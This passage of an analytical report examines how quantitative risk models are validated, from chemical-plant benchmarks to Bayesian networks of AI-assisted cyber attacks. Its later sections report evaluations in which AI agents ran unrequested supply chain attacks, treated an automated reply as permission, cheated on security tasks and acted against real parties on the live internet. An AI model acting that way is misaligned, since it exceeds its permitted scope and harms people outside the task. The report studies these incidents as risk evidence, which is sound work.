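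Like a Bayesian network, the barometer turns evidence about parts of a system into a probability for the whole. The analysts choose an accident scenario, identify its most important safety barriers and select indicators of each barrier's condition. They score each indicator on a common scale, such as 1 to 6, and use a weighted sum of the scores to set the barrier's failure probability. They then enter that probability in a bow-tie diagram to recalculate the risk. The method is quick enough for frequent updates, but it may leave out some causes or rest on unrealistic assumptions.

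In the reality check, the researchers search records of past accidents at similar installations for scenarios and causes that the method would have missed. The records come from European, French and British databases and from published research. The check can show, for instance, that a method identifies broken equipment well but human error badly. Like the replays of ship accidents, it cannot test the probabilities, because it leaves out safe operation.

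Rae and colleagues describe a reality check in which Suokas and Pyy compared the hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the accidents and incidents that happened there over the following years. Suokas and Pyy found significant gaps in the analyses, which were weakest on problems of management and design.

For the benchmark, the researchers chose TEC2O, an established method for updating how often equipment leaks. It uses the formula

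F(t) = F₀ × TMF × MMF

F₀ is the baseline leak frequency, TMF is a factor for technical condition, such as age and corrosion, and MMF is a factor for management, such as training and maintenance. If the baseline is one leak in 1,000 years and the factors are 2 and 1.5, the updated frequency is three leaks in 1,000 years.

The researchers chose TEC2O partly because it resembles the barometer, which makes the two easy to compare but weakens the test. Both methods score indicators on a fixed scale and take a weighted sum of the scores. If a weighted sum is the wrong way to combine them, perhaps because two mild problems together are far worse than either alone, both methods will be wrong in the same way.

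The statistics are also a poor choice for this purpose because they don't depend on the size of the numbers. The researchers compare the two methods' results over time by their kurtosis, which describes how peaked or heavy-tailed a distribution is, and their skewness, which describes how lopsided it is. They interpret kurtosis as a sign of how sensitive a method is to changes and skewness as a sign of how cautious it is.

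Suppose a method puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 for four months and 6 in 10,000 for the fifth. The skewness is 1.5 and the kurtosis 3.25. Another method would give the same two statistics if its figures were all ten times higher, or if they were 101 in 10,000 and then 106 in 10,000, although the risk would then barely change. Comparing the average risk and the percentage change from month to month would answer the researchers' questions more directly.

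In the peer review, experts and operating staff check whether the analysis is complete, coherent and accurate. They may notice a missing barrier or an indicator that nobody at the installation records, but as with the walkthroughs of the cable network, they can seldom tell whether a small probability is right. Standards for risk analysis still rely heavily on peer review. Rae and colleagues observe that usually only an expert reviewer can find the flaws in an analysis, and that there is little evidence on how well such reviews work.

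### A maturity model for risk analyses

Reviewers can also use Rae and colleagues' levels of flaws as a checklist. The list draws on standards, academic criticism, published peer reviews and the researchers' own experience. An analysis reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws listed at the levels below.

| Level | Condition of the analysis | Typical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | A reader cannot reconstruct how the analysts did the work | Missing sources, unclear methods, ambiguous results |
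| 2. Invalid | Errors in the analysis are much larger than the uncertainty under study | A wrong description of the plant, no human error, results far below known accident rates |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | Errors are about as large as that uncertainty | False independence, careless use of expert opinion |
| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent people can still disagree because data or science is lacking | Disputed data, untested assumptions |
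| Ω. Ideal | No systematic uncertainty remains | None, but no real analysis can reach this level |

Several of the ASSURANCE disagreements fit this scheme. A team that used the wrong length of pipe made a Level 2 error, which it could correct by checking the plant's drawings. The dispute about ammonia on water belongs at Level 4, because only new experiments could settle it. The barrier model of the gas liquefaction plant, discussed earlier, has a Level 2 flaw, since it implied 0.04 accidents where the plant recorded three. The offshore turbine network, also discussed earlier, arguably remains at Level 1, because its probabilities have no unit of time.

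Documentation comes first because reviewers need it to find the other flaws. For example, readers can check one ASSURANCE team's estimate of arm failures only because the report lists the team's assumptions. The team assumed six ship visits a year and 6.8 arm failures per million visits, which gives 41 failures per million years, but it published 4.1. For the rerun it assumed eight visits and correctly calculated 54, so the first figure seems to have a misplaced decimal point.

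The ordering can produce odd results. In principle, a single Level 1 flaw keeps an analysis at the bottom, so a careful study with no record of which version of the plant's drawings it used would rank below a fully documented study that ignores human error. Rae and colleagues defend the order by arguing that a competent engineer can allow for flaws that are visible in the report, but nobody can safely use an analysis whose basis is unknown.

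### Why agreement is not proof

An analysis is repeatable if a reader can follow the record and reproduce the result. Repeatability lets others check the work, but it does not guarantee that the result is accurate. In a benchmark, disagreement between teams can show that some results are inaccurate, but agreement does not confirm accuracy because the teams may share data and mistakes.

Agreement between teams is better evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two teams has a 50% chance of getting the right answer and, when wrong, is equally likely to reach any of ten wrong answers. If the teams work independently, they will both be right 25% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 2.5% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are right is 25 / 27.5, or 91%. But if both teams take their figures from the same handbook,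 they will always agree, and the chance that they are right remains 50%.

In the ASSURANCE results, two teams gave exactly the same frequency for a failure of the ship's unloading arm, 480 per million years, because both had assumed eight ship visits a year and 60 failures per million visits. Counting these as two independent estimates would give the assumed failure rate twice the weight it deserves.

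Teams can also share an assumption that none of them questions. Rae and colleagues reviewed an analysis that put the probability of a mechanical containment system failing at 1 in 10⁷², because the analysts had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. If each bolt has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, multiplying the twelve probabilities gives that figure. A second team with the same assumption and the same bolt data would have reached the same result. But if there were even a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fitter had left all the bolts loose, both teams would have underestimated the probability of failure by a factor of 10⁶⁸.

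## Bayesian networks of AI catastrophe and how they have been checked

The ASSURANCE teams could visit the ammonia store they assessed, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so any estimate of its probability has to rely on judgement. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues found that most research on such catastrophes describes scenarios without giving them probabilities.

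*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is a close relative of the engineering studies, a failure-mode analysis that scores the pathways by which AI might cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The scores have no calibrated relation to the probability of that catastrophe, and the paper openly acknowledges this. It does explain how to combine probabilities if somebody can supply them. With C for the catastrophe and X for a permanent loss of humanity's potential, the accounting amounts to

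P(X) = P(C) × P(X | C) + P(X and not C)

The last term covers losses without a catastrophe, such as a gradual change in institutions that permanently takes away people's control over their lives. The formula holds whatever the numbers are, so it does not help to find them.

Modellers have produced numbers for a narrower and better documented harm, cyber attacks by people who use AI. Jackson and colleagues' workshop report compares two leading proposals. One is a set of nine networks from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The other is a plan from the University of California, Berkeley, for networks that would show when AI crosses a risk threshold. Members of both groups wrote the report, so it is not an outside review of either proposal.

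### Nine networks of AI-assisted attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each network's outcome node is the expected economic damage per year, in US dollars. It is the product of four factors, shown here with invented figures.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
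|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $132 million | 2.64 |

Murray and colleagues call the increase "uplift". They divide it among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Because the factors are multiplied together, this only requires comparing logarithms. In the example, the higher success probability accounts for ln 1.6 / ln 2.64, or 48%, of the uplift.

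To estimate the probability of success, they break each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one computer to another. An attack succeeds only if every step in the network succeeds. With sᵢ for success at step i and B for the AI's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), the network calculates

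P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

The formula assumes that each step depends only on the one before it. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the whole attack fails if any step fails, but that is not sufficient. The assumption gives an exact result if success at each step implies that all the earlier steps succeeded, but they also write that the steps in the formula need not follow the order of the attack. Suppose three steps each succeed half the time, the first and third always succeed or fail together, and the second is independent of both. The attack then succeeds 25% of the time, but the formula gives 12.5%. Experts can avoid the error by estimating each step's probability as if all the earlier steps had succeeded.

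This kind of dependence is likely. According to the workshop report, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, yet most current risk models treat such parameters as independent. Conditioning every step on a benchmark score captures part of the dependence. Modelling the rest takes a lot of work, because ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be correlated.

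Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks cannot answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed if another did. Their networks mainly multiply forwards from a benchmark score to a sum of money, whereas the gas-release network could be used to reason back from an explosion to a failed detector.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

The modellers first estimated the risk without AI, using reports from government agencies, the police, security companies and the press. These sources have large gaps because attackers publicise only their successes, victims often keep quiet, and almost nobody publishes success rates for individual steps in an attack. Attackers also adapt to new defences, which quickly makes models built on past data obsolete, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

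They then used two benchmarks to represent what an AI system can do. Cybench has 40 security puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies paid people to find. They converted the scores to probabilities in four steps, following the method in their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

1. The modellers rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select five. For Cybench, they use the time that the fastest human team needed. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so a language model ranks its tasks in four ways, the modellers combine the rankings, and a cybersecurity expert ranks some of the tasks as a check.
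2. They match each factor in the network to one benchmark. Steps that involve exploiting software, for example, generally go with BountyBench.
3. They ask experts to imagine that attackers have an AI system able to complete every task up to a given level of difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess for the factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them.
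4. They fit a probability distribution to the answers.

The third step, the conversion itself, rests entirely on judgement. Murray and colleagues write that there is "no objectively verifiable data" linking a benchmark score to a change in any of the factors. An expert may know that an AI system solved a competition puzzle that took the best human team two hours, but still has to guess how much more often a ransomware gang with that system would break into a company.

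The first two steps add their own errors. AI systems do not all solve tasks in the same order, so the modellers have to approximate when they turn a score into a single "hardest task completed". They set the best available AI at 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, as of October 2025. The scale also stops at the hardest selected task on each benchmark, so the networks give the same result for every AI system that can complete both tasks.

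The benchmark scores probably contributed little to the estimate for amateur phishing, for example, though that estimate may be right. Of the nine scenarios, amateur phishing had the largest uplift from the best available AI. Yet neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, which Murray and colleagues list as a limitation. The explanations that came with the estimates mention AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about victims, which neither benchmark measures.

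### Nine experts and a language model

The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. This one network has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so it required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The process takes weeks or months.

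For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They described five imaginary specialists to it and asked it to answer as each one. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario, so its answers can be compared with those of real experts.

The two groups' probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average and 15% at most. The language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. These gaps compound because the network multiplies four factors, three of which are quantities. If all three were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In some cases, the experts' estimates of total uplift were more than ten times the language model's.

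The experts also disagreed about quantities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert's figure for a factor with AI assistance was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the figure without AI. Another gave the same answers for every level of AI capability.

The five imaginary specialists agreed more than the real ones did. Murray and colleagues note that this could be genuine agreement or a lack of variety in the personas, and research on existential risk from AI supports the second explanation. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of many language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' ran from 0% to 70%. The models' answers also rose with price, from 7.0% for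 a typical model at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. A panel of language models can therefore make an answer look certain when experts are deeply divided, and a modeller can change that answer by choosing a different language model.

The workshop report also raises a concern about circularity, because the language models making the estimates have the same kind of architecture as the systems they assess. As language models become more capable and more aware of how people evaluate them, their estimates could become biased in ways that are hard to detect without outside data. The report also describes more encouraging work. In one study, language models produced useful starting probabilities for statistical models, but the researchers tested them on structured problems such as clinical classification. Another study found that language models' cybersecurity estimates were coherent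 and plausible in direction, which does not show that they were accurate.

### How the networks handle uncertainty

Murray and colleagues calculate the total by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many runs, the software picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Using only one expert per run affects the average. Suppose one expert thinks AI raises each of the four factors by 50% and another thinks it changes nothing. Their totals are 5.06 and 1 times the risk without AI, an average of 3.03. Averaging their answers for each factor before multiplying would give only 1.25⁴, or 2.44.

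For quantities, the modellers fit a distribution called PERT, with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

A long upper tail therefore raises the mean well above the best guess. If the damage from an attack is most likely $0.5 million but could be anything from $0.2 million to $2 million, the mean is $0.7 million.

This helps to explain why the best available AI lowered the expected damage in two of the nine scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, while raising it in the other seven. According to the language model's explanations, current AI tools might also mislead attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found that the model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the networks without AI. To continue the example, suppose the model raised the best guess to $0.55 million but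 gave a range of $0.4 million to $0.7 million. The mean would then be $0.55 million, a fall of 21%, even though the model's estimate of the most likely damage had increased.

In the ransomware scenario, by contrast, the experts' average uplift was above the middle half of the simulated values, so at least three quarters of those values were below the average. A few very high estimates can cause this. For example, if nine simulations give a twofold increase and the tenth gives an 82-fold increase, the average is a tenfold increase, although no simulation gave a result close to that.

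### What the reported checks cover

Murray and colleagues checked their networks in several ways, most of which have a counterpart in the engineering studies.

| Check | Kind of check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One expert reads each network without AI, and one reads all the language model's estimates | Face validity | The modellers usually accepted suggested changes to the networks without AI |
| Experts and the language model estimate the same scenario | Benchmark exercise | Close on probabilities, far apart on quantities |
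| Total risk should rise when AI can complete harder tasks | Axiom test | The experts' estimates passed and the language model's failed |
| Measure how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty | Sensitivity analysis | All four factors contributed similarly |

None of these checks compares predicted losses with the losses from later attacks. The comparison between experts and the language model comes closest to an independent test, but it covers one of nine scenarios, and the model is not fully independent of the experts because its information about cyber attacks comes partly from what people have written about them.

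Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the expert reviewers saw finished numbers, which may have pulled the reviewers' own estimates towards those numbers. Like the experts interviewed about the wind farm cable, the reviewers would also find it easier to spot a missing step than a wrong probability.

The failed axiom test did expose a fault in the language model's estimates, because for some factors a harder task lowered the risk. This should never have happened, since the model was told that the imagined AI could complete every task up to and including the one described. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have been influenced by how relevant a task was to the attack, or may reflect the tasks' difficulty better than the official ranking does. Either way, the estimates for these factors do not follow the difficulty ranking that the networks depend on.

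They describe the results as illustrative, warn against reading them as forecasts and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. But they think the results can support relative and directional conclusions, such as which risks deserve priority. Even those conclusions are doubtful for the eight scenarios that rely on the language model alone, because the width of the model's ranges can determine whether AI appears to raise or lower a risk. In the espionage network, all four factors fell.

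### A network designed to set thresholds

The Berkeley group began with the thresholds that AI companies publish. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticise their vague terms, such as "meaningful" uplift, and the simple line they draw between safe and risky. Few of the thresholds contain a number. The company Magic based its cyber threshold partly on a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework treated a doubling of an operator's productivity as high risk, but the company later removed that measure.

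Jackson and colleagues instead propose a network whose outcome is whether an AI-enabled threat crosses a threshold that should trigger action, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Its other nodes would represent attackers, AI capabilities and defences. One node might describe the quality of AI-written attack code, with "expert-level" as a possible state. The probabilities would come from past incidents, research, tests of AI systems and experts. They illustrate the method with phishing, turning a general concern into measurable variables, but do not propose a definitive threshold. They list validation as a step in building such a network.

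They also suggest combining opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of imaginary observations, with a larger number for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert thinks 20% of phishing attempts will succeed, and records later show 4 successes in 40 attempts. If the opinion counts as 10 observations, the combined estimate is (2 + 4) / 50, or 12%. If it counts as 200, the combined estimate is (40 + 4) / 240, or about 18%, so the records barely change the expert's estimate.

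The method therefore depends on experts judging accurately how much they know. Murray and colleagues checked whether their nine experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. This suggests that stated confidence is a poor basis for weighting opinions, although the correlation does not measure accuracy, because the group's average may itself be wrong.

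The Berkeley design has nodes for defence, while the SaferAI networks leave out both the improvements defenders might make in response to AI and the safeguards AI companies build into their products. Neither design easily represents attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other, because a Bayesian network cannot contain a loop.

### The case for publishing uncertain numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that a number with stated assumptions is easier to criticise than a verbal judgement. Two specialists may both call a risk "significant" when one thinks AI will double the number of ransomware gangs and the other thinks it will double the damage per attack. A network shows where they disagree. The exercise with nine experts gives some support for this argument, since most of the disagreement was about the quantities and little was about the probabilities of success. A researcher with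 limited time would now know to study how many attackers there are.

The workshop report adds that several imperfect models may agree on which measures work best even when their totals differ. Similarly, the ASSURANCE teams ranked most of the ammonia releases alike, although their frequency estimates were very different. But models that rely on the same experts, benchmarks or language model may all produce the same wrong ranking.

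The argument seems strongest in principle for comparing safeguards, although the SaferAI networks do not yet include any. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI system. In the invented example, full access adds $82 million a year to the expected damage. If 90% of attackers now have access, a safeguard that lowers the figure to 60% saves $24.6 million a year, and a stricter one that lowers it to 30% saves $49.2 million. The stricter safeguard prevents more damage whatever the true uplift is, but at an extra $20 million a year it is worth buying only if the estimate is roughly right. If the true uplift were a tenth of the estimate, the stricter safeguard would save only about $2.5 million a year more than the other.

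Murray and colleagues also draw a comparison with aviation and nuclear power, which started with crude quantitative methods and took decades to develop them. The workshop report takes inspiration from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The comparison is weak in one respect, because nuclear engineers could improve their estimates partly by counting the frequent failures of pumps and valves, while the experts who convert benchmark scores into probabilities have no similar record.

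### When an estimate becomes a limit

People can use a published number in ways its authors advise against. This is a real risk here because both groups state that setting thresholds is one of their aims. Murray and colleagues hope such models will help policymakers define risk thresholds in terms of expected harm. Regulators already have a reason to look for such figures, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods of estimating and modelling systemic risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not specify these methods.

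Suppose a regulator prohibited the release of any AI system that more than tripled the expected damage from ransomware. If the estimates differed tenfold, the experts' estimate of the increase might be a factor of 12 and the language model's a factor of 1.2. Releasing the system would be illegal under the first estimate and legal under the second, so the company would have an incentive to use the language model's.

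Expected damage also fits some legal definitions badly. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from a thousand attacks that cost $1 million each or from a 1% chance of one that costs $100 billion, but only the larger attack would exceed the law's damage threshold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extremes poorly and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

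A related problem is that uplift, expressed as a ratio, is undefined for attacks that only AI makes possible. If amateurs never sabotage uranium plants today, for example, the number of attackers without AI is zero. Murray and colleagues chose common and realistic attacks partly because data exist for them, so they left out some of the scenarios that worry people most. Participants in the workshop concluded that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only selected scenarios. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe.

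Defenders of the networks can argue that somebody will set a limit anyway, and that a network lets outsiders find the assumption that determined the result. Without a network, a company that promises to act on "meaningful uplift" must still decide whether a new system has reached that point, and outsiders cannot see which probabilities, if any, it had in mind. This is a good reason to publish a network and its inputs, but publication does not make the total accurate enough to serve as a limit.

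## Evidence needed before relying on a network of AI catastrophe

How much evidence a network needs depends on how people will use it. A network can help a committee find out why its members disagree even if some of its probabilities are wrong, but a regulator who uses one to approve an AI system needs the probabilities to be right. The table gives a test for each of three uses, the result that would count as a pass, and the state of the data. Each use also requires passing the tests above it, so a network used to check a limit should pass all three.

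| Use | Test | Pass | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organising discussion | Separate teams build a network from the same description of a threat | The teams can trace every large difference between their results to an arc, a table entry or a definition | Cheap to collect; one partial example |
| Ranking safeguards | Testers measure each safeguard's effect, and modellers repeat the ranking with other credible diagrams | The same safeguard comes first each time | Obtainable for current AI models |
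| Comparing a probability with a limit | Modellers register forecasts for the nodes that can be counted, and outsiders score the forecasts and the experts behind them | The forecasts beat a simple baseline, and the whole credible range of results is on one side of the limit | Some for the countable nodes, none for the catastrophe |

### Organising discussion and ranking safeguards

Teams that build networks separately must find out why they differ for the exercise to succeed, but they do not have to agree. The ASSURANCE organisers, for example, discovered that two teams had assumed different lengths for the same pipe. The exercise fails if the teams cannot find the reason, perhaps because they use the same word for different things. One team might count an AI agent (a system that carries out a long task by itself) as "out of control" when it ignores an instruction, and another only when nobody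 can shut it down.

SaferAI's study of AI-assisted cyber attacks compared nine experts with a language model. This comparison is a partial example, because both filled in tables for a diagram the modellers had already drawn. A full exercise would take specialists weeks or months but would not need a record of past disasters.

A ranking of safeguards must still hold when the network's structure changes. Suppose a company can afford either access controls, which would halve misuse by outsiders, or a monitor, which would stop 30% of harmful actions from any source. The only risk in its network is misuse by outsiders, with a probability of 2 in 1,000 a year. Access controls would reduce that probability by 1 in 1,000 and the monitor by 0.6 in 1,000, so the company buys access controls.

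Now suppose another team adds a pathway in which an AI agent does serious harm that nobody requested, with a probability of 3 in 1,000. Access controls still remove 1 in 1,000, but the monitor now removes 1.5 in 1,000. Testing the entries in the original diagram would not have revealed the missing pathway. The company can also use the second diagram to decide what to investigate, which is whether the added pathway's probability exceeds about 1.3 in 1,000, since above that the monitor is the better choice.

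Testers also need to measure the effects of the safeguards. They can run the same AI model with and without a safeguard and count the harmful actions. A large effect can be detected in a few runs, but distinguishing between two similarly effective safeguards takes many. If one monitor lowers the rate of harmful actions from 30% to 20% and another lowers it to 15%, a conventional test needs about 900 runs with each monitor for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

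### Why intermediate nodes are the practical target

A network has intermediate nodes between the root causes and the catastrophe, which represent events such as an AI agent attempting an attack or a filter failing to stop it. Some of these events happen often enough to be counted.

Suppose a network gives such an event a probability of 5% when the true figure is 15%. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the test results favour the true figure. It is the probability of getting those results if 15% is right, divided by their probability if 5% is right. Each trial in which the event happens multiplies the ratio by 0.15/0.05, or 3. Each trial in which it does not happen multiplies the ratio by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the average gain per trial is

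0.15 × ln 3 + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.95) = 0.070

A ratio of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.00. That takes 3.00/0.070, or about 43, independent trials on average.

For a rare event with a predicted probability of 1 in 10,000 and a true probability of 3 in 10,000, the average gain per trial is only 0.00013, so reaching the same ratio takes about 23,000 trials. In both cases the prediction is wrong by a factor of three and the trials contain between six and seven events on average, so the cases differ almost entirely in how long the tester has to wait. If these are yearly probabilities of catastrophe, the test takes about 23,000 years, and a severe enough catastrophe would end it after the first event.

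Forty-three is an average, and a batch of 43 trials would reach a ratio of 20 to 1 slightly less than half the time. A batch of 100 would do so more than 80% of the time. The tester can also check the ratio after every trial and stop when it reaches 20. If 5% is correct, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool with a related purpose, optstop, which continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable.

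The calculation assumes independent trials. Repeated runs of one AI model in one simulated office may be independent trials of its behaviour there, but together they are only one observation of how AI models behave in general. A network meant to cover next year's models needs evidence from several models as well as several hundred runs.

### Frequencies that change with the model

In September 2026, AISI published measurements of an intermediate event. It counted how often OpenAI models in simulated security tests carried out a supply chain attack, which tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the test. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

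A modeller who filled in a table from the tests on Sol would therefore have been wrong about Astra by a factor of nearly five. Testing Astra would have exposed the error quickly, since about 12 runs on average are enough to favour 29.2% over 6.3% by 20 to 1, but someone has to repeat the tests for each new model.

The 29.2% also belongs to one row of a probability table. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra and switched off the classifiers designed to block such activity. Astra often requested permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks. The test did not measure the row for a company that runs the model with its classifiers on and has a person answering its questions. AISI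 considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation.

The definition of the node matters as much as the conditions. OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its own alignment evaluations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, but more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. These findings are compatible with AISI's, because a model can break fewer rules in general while committing one serious kind of violation more often. A network with a single node called "AI exceeds its instructions" would therefore rank the two models in opposite orders depending on whether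 it used OpenAI's data or AISI's.

Some frequencies change much less between models. The Decoder reports AISI's results for cheating, in which a model uses shortcuts or prohibited actions to solve a security task. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. The highest rate, for GPT-5.4, comes from 67 cheating runs out of 475, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 18%. That is precise enough to use in a table for that model and those tasks. However, a stable cheating rate does not show that other kinds of misbehaviour are stable too. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at similar rates, 11.4% and 12.6%, but only Sol completed any of the unrequested supply chain attacks.

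AISI also has a count from a real incident during one of its own evaluations. It ran a security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs (8%) an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, so the objection that the model was reacting to a simulation does not apply. But 17 of the 19 recorded actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, so 8% is not the rate for any particular model and would have been different if AISI had tested the models in different proportions.

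### A capability that went from zero to every run

In December 2026, AISI reported an even larger jump in a capability. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

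Testing was cheap once the range existed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, so 43 runs would cost roughly $18,000. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller shift on a different set of security challenges, where Astra solved 86 of 226 and Sol 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, so the results show no difference between them there.

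A set-up error gave the models more access inside Zero Energy than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began from what AISI calls a position of assumed compromise. The test therefore measured the probability of success given a foothold, although AISI had meant to include gaining that foothold. An analyst who entered the result in a Bayesian network as the probability for the whole attack would leave out that step. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

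The range also had no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Tests on the range did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which the SaferAI networks require. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the results neither prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation nor provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

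Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the agency nevertheless advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The structure of the SaferAI networks may still be sound, but their results for the "best available AI" are for the best system as of October 2025, which is now old.

### Forecasts registered in advance

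AISI had expected Zero Energy to withstand every AI model released in 2026. If the people who build a test cannot predict when an AI model will pass it, modellers should not assume that their own experts can. Modellers can check by publishing the experts' forecasts before each test and comparing their accuracy with that of a simple rule.

AISI's supply chain figures can illustrate the comparison. Before the tests on Astra, a forecaster could have predicted the same rate as Sol's, 6.3%, or extended the rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol in a straight line. The table gives the average logarithmic score per run if Astra's true rate was 29.2%, with lower scores being better.

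| Forecast for Astra | Probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No change from Sol | 6.3% | 0.85 |
| Straight line through the two earlier models | 12.6% | 0.70 |
| Even odds | 50% | 0.69 |
| True rate | 29.2% | 0.60 |

Carrying the old figure forward scored worse than guessing 50% with no information. To improve on these crude rules, a network would have needed a score below 0.69, which is the score for guessing 50%. A modeller who had entered GPT-5.5's result as a probability of zero would have received an infinite penalty as soon as Sol completed an attack. One result proves little, so a network would pass only if it beat these rules over a series of tests chosen beforehand.

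Human forecasters have struggled to beat simple rules. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, which favoured the simple rules. A fair test of a network should therefore include events that could easily go either way.

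The forecasters underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and domain experts gave 24.6%. Multiplying each group's probabilities across the four measures favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this calculation assumes the outcomes are independent. If unexpectedly fast general progress explains all four, the evidence favours the experts by closer to 3 to 1.

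The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reaches a similar conclusion about a newer panel, saying recent results suggest that the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader's comment on the page notes that 33% was only five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them. With so few problems, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's score runs from 15% to 58%, so this result alone would be weak evidence.

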